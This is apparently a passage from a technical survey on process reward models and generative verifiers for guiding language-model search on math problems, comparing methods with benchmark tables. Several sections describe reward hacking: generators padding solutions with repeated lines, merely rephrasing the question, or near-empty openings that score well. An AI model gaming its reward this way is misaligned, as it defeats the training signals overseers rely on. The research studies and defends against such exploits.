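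The method can teach the PRM only about mistakes the deceiver learns to make. The finished PRM accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where its conditions were not guaranteed. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the deceiver rarely produced errors of this kind.

The game does not cover some failures. The deceiver must stay close to a reference step and is penalised for writing anything correct, so it is not trained to produce an empty opening line such as "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", padding, or a sound solution to a different problem, none of which contains a false step. A PRM trained this way could become excellent at spotting subtle errors and still give full marks to that opening line.

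Shihab and Afrin tried a more targeted repair, training the Qwen PRM on edits that had wrongly raised its scores. In their most carefully matched comparison, the number of problems with a successful edit fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, but the worst remaining edit still raised the score by about 0.2. Training on random edits worked at least as well as training on those their search had collected. They also used the PRM to choose among four solutions, but it chose correctly every time before and after the repair, so the test was too easy to show whether the repair would help a search.

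## Step scores on long reasoning traces

Adversarial training makes a PRM stricter about false steps. This suits short solutions but not reasoning models, which are language models trained to think at length before they answer. Their traces, the text of that thinking, contain guesses, mistakes, checks and restarts. On the fraction problem, a reasoning model might write the denominator as 7 − 3x, reach 14/11, notice that the result is not a whole number, reread the question and start again with 3x − 7. A PRM that correctly marks the first line as wrong could make a beam search drop this trace before the model writes the correction.

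### Mistakes that the trace later corrects

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) traces the problem to the training data. Models that write short solutions rarely recover from a mistake, so developers usually train PRMs on each wrong solution only up to its first error. The training data therefore contains almost no sound steps that follow a wrong one.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had wrong steps that the model later corrected. The table shows how often three 7-billion-parameter PRMs accepted the solutions as correct.

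| PRM | No wrong steps | Wrong steps, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

Solutions with corrections probably also come from harder problems, so the corrections may not explain the whole gap. Some of the low scores are accurate because the steps are wrong. They cause problems when they are combined into one score for the whole solution. If that score is the minimum of the step scores, a single mistake keeps it low even after the trace corrects the mistake. Taking the product can give even a flawless trace a low score, since 100 steps at 0.98 multiply to only 0.13.

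Rollout labels err in the other direction, because a wrong step can get a good label if the completer repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects for this by having a language model read the continuation and mark the step incorrect if the continuation had to fix it. The new label measures the step's correctness better, but it is a worse forecast of whether the trace reaches the right answer, because the repaired trace did reach it. The new label is therefore not obviously better for guiding a search.

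Rollout labels also depend more on the completer as solutions get longer. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with a Qwen completer and a Llama completer, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and they matched less often in solutions with more steps. Labelling about a million steps with eight rollouts each took roughly 23,000 GPU-hours.

Their alternative is to have a reasoning model label every step, including those after the first error. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect, while one that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples labelled this way. The generator was a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had fine-tuned to write long traces. When choosing among 64 finished solutions to each MATH problem, the new PRM picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared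 with 77.8% for the best of five rivals. In greedy search with eight candidates per step, its lead shrank to five problems out of 500 (75.0% against 74.0%). The better labels clearly helped the PRM judge finished traces, but there is little evidence yet that they made it better at guiding search.

### DeepSeek's decision against step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into these difficulties while building R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's R1 paper as saying that it is "challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". Cheng and colleagues cite the R1 paper for a second problem, reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in a learned reward. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards instead.

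This account explains one developer's choice in early 2025. The reward-hacking objection concerns training, so it applies less to search with a fixed generator. The objection persists, though. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) still described the quality of PRM scores as a bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

### Step quality that rises and then falls

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, tested PRM-guided search on long traces, using generators of several sizes and several mathematics benchmarks. They found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods that use no PRM. They attribute this to "step quality degradation", meaning that the expected quality of a step either rises to a peak and then falls, or falls from the start.

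Their remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, halts the search when it detects the peak. It relies on z-scores, which express how far a score lies from a local average in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{r-\bar r}{s},$$

where r is the PRM's score, r̄ the average of the scores it is compared with and s their standard deviation. Suppose the comparison is with the preceding steps, which average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A step that scores 0.70 then has a z-score of −2, a clear drop. On a hard problem where every step scores about 0.30, a fixed cutoff of 0.70 would stop the search immediately, but a z-score would not. The method outperformed both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM.

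Whether the decline is a sign of exploitation depends on what "quality" measures. If it measures the correctness of each step, it could fall because later steps are harder or build on earlier mistakes. If it measures the chance of reaching the right answer, a fall would be stronger evidence of exploitation. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) prove in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that this chance stays the same on average while a model continues in a fixed way, so choosing steps by useful scores should raise it. If it fell over a fixed set of traces, with finished ones still counted, the PRM's choices must be worse than random.

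The success of the stopping rule suggests that exploitation is not the main cause. An exploited PRM would keep giving high scores while the reasoning got worse, so a rule based on those scores would be unlikely to stop at the peak. A stronger test would compare guided and unguided traces on the same problems. Exploitation would be the likelier explanation if quality fell only in the guided traces while their scores stayed high, but an equal fall in both would mean that the search was not the cause.

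A decline can also appear without any trace getting worse. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the running traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes by making each model answer every 512 tokens on a side branch while the original trace continued. They used six reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, without PRM-guided search. The table shows results for two of these models, in percentage points, on the harder MATH problems between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

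| Generator | Accuracy among unfinished traces | Change within the same traces | Effect of traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |

The unfinished traces improved, and accuracy among them fell only because traces on easier problems had already finished. The same was true wherever accuracy among unfinished traces declined. A curve of average step quality that leaves out finished traces could bend downward for the same reason.

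### What early stopping can gain

Models sometimes abandon a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found 379 places where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer and continued the reasoning from each four times. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a few problems. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an audit of ten stopping methods on five reasoning models, also found that correct intermediate answers can turn wrong, and that some models keep reasoning inside the final answer when forced to stop.

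Stopping unguided traces early can improve accuracy only slightly. Using the correct answers to stop every trace at its best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, while saving 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules tested on the smaller model raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping a guided search early could improve accuracy more if the search damages the traces, because it would also prevent further bad selections.

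A rollout-trained PRM also lacks half of the information needed to decide when to stop, because it estimates the chance that the trace will end correctly but not the chance that the current answer is correct. For example, two traces might both have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being correct. Stopping would help the first trace and hurt the second, but even a perfect rollout-trained PRM would give both the same score. Z-scores add information about how the score changes, but they cannot show whether the current answer is more likely to be correct than the final one.

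### How often to score

A search can call the PRM less often instead of stopping early. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) controls this with a setting g, the number of steps between calls.

1. Score the candidates and keep the best ones.
2. Extend each survivor by g − 1 steps without scoring or branching.
3. Write several alternative next steps for each survivor, and return to step 1.

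With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. When g equals the length of the solution, it is roughly best-of-N, which is what Chen and colleagues call it, but their procedure would still discard some first steps and finish only the rest.

Suppose a search keeps 16 prefixes, writes four continuations of each and produces 12-step solutions. With g = 1, it generates 768 steps and scores 768 candidates, while with g = 3, it generates 384 steps and scores 256 candidates. Most of the reduction comes from extending only the candidates the search keeps.

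Chen and colleagues tested scoring intervals of one to four steps. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator and the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the PRM, scoring every third step reached about 88% accuracy on MATH. Scoring every step reached 87.5% and used four times as much compute. Scoring every second step worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while scoring every step worked best on MATH for the weaker Llama 3.2 3B.

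They then chose the interval for each difficulty level and budget using 250 separate MATH problems. The table shows accuracy on the 500 test problems with the 7-billion-parameter generator.

| Candidates | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse Verifier Tree Search | Tuned interval | Compute relative to beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
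| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The saving in compute is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. The tuned method's lead over Diverse Verifier Tree Search is less than a point, within the standard error of about 1.3 points. The method also relies on MATH's difficulty labels, which a new problem would not have.

Scoring less often gives the search fewer chances to promote an overrated step. At the 5% risk per selection in the earlier example, a search has a 54% chance of getting through 12 selections without an error and an 81% chance of getting through four. But less frequent scoring also gives the generator more time to go wrong before the next score, which may be why the weakest generator needed frequent scoring. The effect of difficulty is less clear. Harder MATH problems required more frequent scoring, but on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent scoring tended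 to work better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME rewards broader exploration, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there.

### Blocks and pruned traces

Chen and colleagues worked with ordinary solutions of about a dozen steps. For long traces, Wang, Zhou and colleagues scored blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of steps, so a 16,000-token trace gets about four scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OVM to do the scoring. For training data, they cut long traces at random points, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue them, and labelled each of the 2.5 million continuations as correct, incorrect or unfinished.

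They compared several scorers on 120 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions, using that same model as the generator and a budget of 256. They used each scorer both to guide a beam search and to weight a vote over independent traces.

| Scorer | Guided search | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| OVM trained on long traces | 45.7% | 43.2% |
| Whole-solution scorer trained on the same data | 42.3% | 40.6% |
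| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 40.2% | 39.8% |

An unweighted majority vote reached 39.7%, so the two existing PRMs added little, whether they guided the search or only weighted the vote. The OVM did better, but it had learned from continuations by the same generator it was guiding, so part of its advantage may come from that match rather than from a special ability to judge long traces. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the guided search still averaged 61.0%, against 59.6% for a majority vote, but it trailed the vote by 7.4 points on AIME 2025, or about two problems out of 30.

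The search also put little selection pressure on the scores. It kept the better of two continuations at each block and ended with a weighted vote, so scoring errors had few chances to make it keep the worse continuation and were unlikely to decide the answer alone.

Other researchers use scores only to discard traces. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a model starts 64 traces, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores the opening of each, and the model finishes only the most promising. This cuts computation by up to 70% without losing accuracy. Openings of 256 tokens were too short to judge well, and using a 72-billion-parameter PRM instead made little difference. Pruning can discard good traces, but the final vote is still among independent traces because pruning never copies bad ones.

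Two papers train scorers specifically for pruning. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) scores each step from the generator's internal activations, and reports higher accuracy and lower latency than its baselines with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) found that a simple linear readout of such activations was poor at predicting quality. It trains a scorer on the share of 32 continuations that succeed, because a label from a single continuation depends too much on luck.

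### Larger reasoning models

The searches over long traces described here used a PRM or OVM with generators of at most 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. These results do not show whether the leading systems of 2026 use step scores, in training or when answering, or would benefit from them. A stronger generator might need less guidance, as Chen and colleagues found among their small models, but it might also write reasoning that a small PRM cannot score accurately. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) argues that even PRMs designed for long traces have limited ability to capture connections between distant steps.

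*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search on larger reasoning models, but ranked prefixes by the model's own probabilities instead of PRM scores. On AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two, while that of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed flat or declined. Using larger models did not make beam search effective with this scorer, though a good PRM might have ranked the prefixes better.

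Their results also suggest that a stopping rule tuned on one model may not suit another. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its shorter traces and 48% of its longer ones. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%, so a rule that cut its traces short could remove reasoning the model needs.

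## Outcome, process and generative verifiers compared

Most of the searches described so far used a PRM that scores each step without explaining the score. A search can instead use an outcome verifier, which learned only from final answers, or a generative verifier, which writes a critique before giving a score. Three measurements help in choosing between them: how well the verifier judges ordinary solutions, how accurate a search is when it uses the verifier's scores, and whether that accuracy lasts as the search considers more candidates. Good judgement of ordinary solutions is only weak evidence of how a verifier will perform in a large search, because the search picks out the few candidates that the verifier scores too highly.

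### An ORM and a PRM in the same search

The cleanest way to see what step labels add is to train both kinds of verifier on the same solutions and let each guide the same search. *Linking Process to Outcome* reports such a comparison. Its researchers built an ORM and a PRM on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained both on the Math-Shepherd data and used them for beam search on MATH, with Qwen2.5-3B as the generator. (An ORM that scores unfinished solutions in this way works as an OVM.)

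With four candidates per round, search guided by the ORM solved 51.9% of the problems and search guided by the PRM solved 52.1%. With 100 candidates, they solved 60.7% and 60.1%. Accuracy varied by about a percentage point between repeated runs, so the step labels made no clear difference. Yu and colleagues found that their PRM reduced the search's coverage more than their OVM did.

Step labels may matter more when the verifier chooses among many finished solutions. As the number of solutions in best-of-N rose from eight to 128, accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 49.2% with an ORM built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and went from 54.2% to 54.6% with a PRM built on the same model. The ORM's decline is about the size of the standard error, but a second ORM, built on Llama 3.1 8B, also declined, from 47.4% to 45.6%, while the matching PRM barely changed.

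An ordinary PRM is therefore not clearly a better guide than a verifier trained on final answers. Two proposed methods are meant to improve on both by changing what the step score measures.

### Scoring a step by its progress

Setlur and colleagues score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. They measure that chance with a second language model, the prover, which finishes the solution from before and after the step. If p is the share of the prover's attempts that reach the right answer, the progress score is

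$$A=p(\text{prefix with the step})-p(\text{prefix without it}).$$

One search method ranks each prefix by the generator's own chance of success from that point, plus the progress score multiplied by a fixed weight α.

Suppose a search can keep only one of two prefixes. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, the latest step lowers the generator's chance of success by 0.05 in one prefix and raises it by 0.20 in the other. The table adds invented starting points. Its prover is best-of-4, meaning the generator makes four attempts and succeeds if any is right.

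| | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's chance before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Generator's chance after the step | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Progress under the best-of-4 prover | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Chance plus progress (α = 1) | 0.53 | 0.68 |

A search that ranks by the chance of success keeps Prefix 1, and one that adds progress keeps Prefix 2.

Prefix 1 is still more likely to succeed, so the plain score is the better guide when choosing a prefix for a single ordinary continuation. The argument for adding a progress term applies to a beam with few places. Every continuation of a strong prefix inherits its high score, even when the latest step was poor, so continuations of one prefix can fill the beam. The progress term offsets part of this advantage, which makes the search more likely to keep prefixes with different beginnings.

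Subtracting the earlier score also cancels some errors. If a verifier overrates a prefix and all its continuations by 0.2, their progress scores are unaffected. Subtraction doesn't help when the score keeps rising along a wrong path. In the fraction problem, the prefix with the reversed denominator scored 0.88 and its best continuation 0.93, while the score on the sound path fell from 0.91 to 0.90. Adding progress to the scores would have widened the wrong path's lead.

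The choice of prover matters because a model that nearly always fails, or nearly always succeeds, gives almost every step a progress score of zero. For example, if the generator succeeds with probability p > 0, a best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which approaches 1 as K grows.

| Change in the generator's chance | Progress, K = 1 | Progress, K = 4 | Progress, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
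| From 1% to 3% | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.35 |
| From 30% to 50% | +0.20 | +0.18 | 0.00 |

The strong prover is the most sensitive on very hard problems but useless on moderate ones. In the experiments, K = 4 worked best with Gemma 2B as the generator. A prover can even be weaker than the generator. When the generator was Gemma 27B, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the generator itself. Setlur and colleagues prove a related result for training, that a good prover has to distinguish the generator's steps from one another without ranking them very differently from how the generator's own chances of success would rank them.

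"Rewarding Progress" reports that beam search with progress scores was 8–10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM on MATH, using Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The abstract says the search reduced compute by a factor of 1.5 to 5, but the discussion of the results gives a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest.

This comparison changes both the search procedure and the verifier, so it doesn't show that progress scores guide a search better than an ORM would. Two other results partly separate these effects. Beam search that ranked prefixes only by the chance of success needed eight times as much compute as the version with progress scores. In best-of-128 with the 9-billion-parameter model, where there was no step-level search, replacing the ORM with the progress-based score gained about 4%, so some of the advantage comes from better selection of finished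 solutions.

Progress scores also gave higher coverage than independent sampling, whereas Yu and colleagues found lower coverage for beam search with 16 or 32 solutions. This is the best evidence that the method keeps useful variety in the beam, but it comes from one family of generators and one benchmark.

Setlur and colleagues observed one exploit of the plain success score. When they used reinforcement learning to train a generator on a strong prover's chance of success, the generator learned only to rephrase the question. A step that only rephrases the question has a progress score of about zero.

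However, a restatement can outrank real steps even though it scores zero. If the prover is better than the generator, many of the generator's real steps will lower the prover's chance of success and so score below zero. Counting restatements in searches with provers of different strengths would show whether this happens, but the paper doesn't report this.

### Tying step scores to the final answer

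Conditional Reward Modeling, the method that *Linking Process to Outcome* proposes, keeps the level of the score but changes how the verifier learns it. For each step t, the verifier predicts hₜ, the probability that this step makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was reachable before. The score of a prefix is

$$S_t=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t).$$

If the three steps of a solution have h values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. The product rule uses the same arithmetic, but an ordinary PRM learns each step's label separately, while this verifier also learns from the product. Training pushes S at the last step toward 1 for solutions with the right answer and toward 0 for those with a wrong one. When the answer is wrong, training also rewards the verifier for locating the step where the solution went wrong.

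The researchers describe S as the chance of reaching the right answer, but before the last step their formula gives the chance that the prefix is still viable. On a very hard problem, a sensible first line may leave the right answer reachable but still be unlikely to lead to it. S also can't rise when a solution gets past its hardest step, whereas a true forecast would.

The method did well in searches that rely heavily on the verifier. The table shows accuracy on MATH with 20 candidates per round and verifiers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Keeping all 20 prefixes amounts to best-of-20, and keeping five is the most selective search.

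| Prefixes kept | ORM | PRM | Conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.3% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 59.9% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

With the ORM and the PRM, accuracy rose when the search kept ten prefixes but fell when it kept five. With the conditional model, accuracy rose again at five. The verifiers built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed the same pattern, but with Llama 3.1 8B the conditional model also did best with ten prefixes.

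Accuracy held up fairly well in larger searches too. Search guided by the 7-billion-parameter conditional model reached 64.1% with 100 candidates, up from 62.9% with 20. With Llama, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 41.0%. Each figure is the best result from three beam widths at that budget. The best width can be picked only after the results are known, so these figures may hide a decline that would appear at a fixed width.

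The strongest evidence on resistance comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a verifier on every final answer but withheld some of the information about where incorrect solutions went wrong. The table shows the verifier's best-of-N accuracy on MATH.

| Share of error locations used | 8 solutions | 32 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
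| 25% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

As the number of solutions grew, accuracy fell by 8.8 points without error locations and rose by 3.6 points with all of them. At eight solutions, using half of the labels appeared slightly better than using all of them, so a test with few solutions would have missed most of the benefit. The experiment used best-of-N, so shared beginnings can't explain the decline. It doesn't show which features the weaker verifiers scored too highly.

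The paper's evidence on reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning. When an ordinary PRM supplied the reward, the PRM's score rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the generator filled its solutions with repeated lines such as "Sum of the first 9 terms". Training with the conditional model stayed stable. Without any reward for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 77.8% on MATH with the conditional model, compared with 71.6% with the ordinary PRM and 76.0% with the minimum-based reward of Cheng and colleagues.

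The formula protects against repetition because the reward for a step, log(1 − hₜ), is never above zero, as with the Clip reward that Gao and colleagues proposed. Padding therefore can't raise the total, but a near-empty reply loses almost nothing. The formula doesn't prevent the generator from collapsing into such replies, although that did not happen in this experiment.

### Verifiers that write a critique

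An ordinary PRM uses the same small amount of computation on an easy step as on a difficult one, whereas a generative verifier can check the algebra in writing before it gives a score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a generative verifier that works this way.

1. The verifier reads the problem and the prefix, then writes a critique that ends each step's check with the verdict "correct" or "incorrect".
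2. A program appends the question "Is the solution correct?"
3. The score is the probability that the verifier answers "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
4. For a more reliable score, the verifier writes several critiques independently and the program averages their scores.

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08 after one critique, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. If three more critiques give scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.05, the average of the four is 0.72. Averaging helps when a critique misses a mistake by chance. If the verifier misses the same mistake every time, all four scores will be wrong, and so will their average.

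Khalifa and colleagues trained their ThinkPRMs with little labelled data. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote critiques of solutions from PRM800K, and they kept 1,000 critiques, covering about 8,100 steps, whose verdicts matched the human labels. For comparison, they trained ordinary PRMs from the same base models on 712,000 labels. However, the smaller ThinkPRMs also learned from critiques written by a 32-billion-parameter model, while the ordinary PRMs learned only from labels.

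The training raised a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's F1 score on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench from 72.8 to 87.3. Without it, the model gave no usable verdict in 13–19% of cases when asked to judge solutions, often because it looped or tried to solve the problem itself. Changing a few words of the instructions could also move the untrained model's F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

These scores are for ordinary solutions. Khalifa and colleagues also tested the verifier in beam search on 100 MATH problems, with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the generator. ThinkPRM with 1.5 billion parameters beat the ordinary PRM of the same size by about 5 percentage points. At 16 beams, it beat the larger RLHFlow PRM trained on DeepSeek solutions by more than 7 points, and averaging four critiques added more than 5 further points. With 100 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points,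 so the size of these gains is uncertain.

A further experiment compared two filters for the training critiques. Keeping only critiques that agreed with every step label produced a much better guide for beam search than requiring agreement only with the final answer, even though the second filter kept about twice as many. Step labels can therefore help a generative verifier guide a search, even if their benefit to ordinary PRMs is less clear.

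In best-of-N on MATH, with Qwen2.5-14B as the generator, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM matched or beat the ordinary PRM at every budget. The difference was larger on 86 graduate-level physics questions, where ThinkPRM led by 8%, or about seven questions, at 32 solutions because the ordinary PRM's accuracy dropped substantially there. On 200 programming problems, ThinkPRM led by 4.5%. Both verifiers were trained only on mathematics, so the written critique seems to help most on unfamiliar problems.

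GenPRM (Zhao et al., 2025) also writes a critique before scoring, and adds verification by code. Running code can check whether 7 × 3 equals 21, but it can show whether multiplication was the right step only if the verifier has translated the question correctly into code.

ThinkPRM's score is the probability of a "yes", which is usually close to 0 or 1. If nearly every sound-looking candidate scores about 1, tiny differences decide which ones the search keeps. Averaging four near-certain verdicts gives only about five distinct levels, too few to rank dozens of candidates finely. Khalifa and colleagues also saw that once the verifier judged one step incorrect, it became more likely to judge later steps incorrect, so it may reject a trace that corrects itself.

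Length and other superficial features are known to sway language models used as judges, which sometimes accept a reply containing only a stock opening phrase. Khalifa and colleagues did not test ThinkPRM on padded or near-empty solutions. A generative verifier that checks only correctness could overrate a near-empty opening line, as the Qwen PRM did.

### What a critique costs

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with an untrained judge using equal numbers of tokens. On 200 problems from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM's F1 score was 7.2 points higher, and the untrained judge got worse when it wrote more than 16,000 tokens. They did not make a similar comparison with an ordinary PRM, which writes nothing and would need more candidates or a larger model to use as much compute as ThinkPRM. The results therefore show that ThinkPRM judges better, but not that it is the better use of a fixed amount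 of compute.

Generative verifiers use much more compute because they write out critiques. ThinkPRM's training critiques averaged 1,037 tokens, and most of its test critiques were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. In the searches by Liu and colleagues with two RLHFlow PRMs, a reasoning step averaged about 50 tokens. At those lengths, one critique takes at least 20 times as many tokens as the step it evaluates, and four critiques take at least 80 times as many.

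An ordinary PRM might not benefit from that budget, since more candidates can lower its accuracy. A fair comparison would therefore use each method's best settings within the budget, and would include a majority vote over many more solutions.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) examines how to divide compute between writing solutions and writing critiques of them. It finds that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of critiques per solution. If this compares exponents, as is usual in such scaling laws, doubling the critiques per solution should go with about 2.8 to 4 times as many solutions. For example, a system with eight solutions and two critiques of each would grow to 23–32 solutions with four critiques of each.

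This rule covers verifiers that judge complete solutions. An accurate critique may help more in a step-level search, especially in early rounds, but the verifier would have to write one for every candidate in every round, so the search would take far more compute.

### Rankings beyond mathematics

The case for step scores is weaker outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and generative versions of both an ORM and a PRM, all four using the same base models. The main test, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and physics. Five generators wrote the solutions, and the verifiers chose among these solutions using best-of-N selection.

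On mathematics problems with human step labels, the results agreed with earlier work. The ordinary PRM beat the ordinary ORM, both generative verifiers beat the ordinary ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. On MMLU-Pro, the generative ORM performed best overall, the ordinary ORM and PRM performed about equally, and the generative PRM came last.

The generative ORM also did well on medicine and law questions, where both generative verifiers clearly beat the ordinary ones. When Lee and colleagues trained the verifiers on one subject at a time, the ordinary verifiers lost much more accuracy than the generative ones, which seem to need less training data.

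Lee and colleagues explain this partly by solution length. As with long reasoning traces, a PRM that takes the minimum or the product of its step scores has more chances to reject a correct solution when there are more steps. They prove that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded.

The theorem is less informative than it sounds. It derives its bound by assuming that an ORM's error does not grow with length, so the contrast partly follows from its assumptions. The proof also multiplies the ordinary PRM's step scores, while the experiments take their minimum.

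Process reward models (PRMs) became worse than outcome reward models at judging longer solutions. Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain over a majority vote fell as average solution length rose (correlation −0.61). Length hardly predicted the ordinary PRM's gain (correlation −0.06).

Longer solutions also contain more corrected mistakes, which PRMs tend to penalise. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions had a wrong step but a correct final answer, and on these the PRMs did much worse than the ORMs. PRMs with 7 billion parameters did even worse than those with 1.5 billion. To check that the ORMs were not just recognising answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance dropped, so they also use the reasoning.

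Label noise is the other part of the explanation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the step labels for MMLU-Pro, because human labels in so many fields would be expensive. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the ordinary PRM deteriorated quickly. The generative PRM was more robust, so random label errors alone can't explain why the generative PRM came last.

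Lee and colleagues blame how they selected the verifier's training critiques. They kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the labels at every step up to the first error. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, a critique survives 81% of the time for a four-step solution and 36% of the time for a 20-step one. The filter therefore removed mostly long solutions, leaving few in the training data. Subjects with a larger shift toward short solutions showed smaller gains, with a correlation of −0.63. But when Lee and colleagues relabelled the data and relaxed the filter, the shift hardly shrank and accuracy did not improve. Their explanation is plausible, but this attempt could not confirm it.

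This ranking seems to conflict with the success of ThinkPRM on physics and programming. Lee and colleagues trained their generative PRM in a similar way, but on machine-made labels in many subjects, while ThinkPRM learned from human labels in mathematics. Clean labels from one field may train a verifier better than noisy labels from the fields it is tested on. Khalifa and colleagues also compared ThinkPRM with ordinary PRMs and untrained judges, not with a generative ORM like the one that did best on MMLU-Pro.

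Lee and colleagues recommend an ordinary PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and answers must come quickly, and a generative ORM when solutions are long or the subject varies. In their timings, with ten critiques per solution, the generative ORM took about 114 times as long as an ordinary verifier. The generative PRM was faster than the generative ORM because it stops at the first error it finds, but it still took about 61 times as long as an ordinary verifier.

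None of these experiments involved a step-level search. A generative ORM is trained to judge finished solutions, so scoring unfinished ones would be a new task. A search could use a step scorer that needs little compute to keep a wide range of prefixes, then use a generative ORM to choose among the finished solutions. This would limit the damage from either verifier's errors. Testing this against a majority vote with the same total compute would show whether the critiques justify the compute they use.

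### The verifiers side by side

The table combines these results with those on ordinary PRMs and OVMs. "No test" means that none of the experiments discussed here covers that point. "One pass" means that the verifier reads the text once and generates no text.

| Verifier | What it measures | Known exploits | Evidence as search grows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Whether a complete solution is right | No test | Slight declines in best-of-N up to 128 solutions | One pass; needs only final answers for training |
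| OVM | Chance that a prefix will end correctly | No test | Coverage below plain sampling at 16 and 32 solutions | One pass; needs only final answers for training |
| Ordinary PRM | Step correctness, or success of rollouts | Padding under the sum or mean; near-empty replies in training | Losses on easy problems at large budgets; larger coverage losses than an OVM | One pass; needs step labels |
| Progress score | Change in a prover's chance of success | No test | Better coverage than plain sampling on MATH | Two scores per candidate; needs rollouts from a prover |
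| Conditional model | Chance that a prefix is still viable | No repetition in training; no test of edited text | Gains up to 100 candidates with Qwen; roughly level with Llama | One pass; needs final answers and error locations |
| Generative PRM | Step correctness, checked in writing | No test | Gains over ordinary PRMs at 16 beams and in best-of-32; no test of larger beam searches | About 61 times an ordinary verifier's time with ten critiques |
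| Generative ORM | Correctness of a complete solution, checked in writing | No test | Best overall in best-of-N across 14 subjects; no test in step-level search | About 114 times an ordinary verifier's time with ten critiques |
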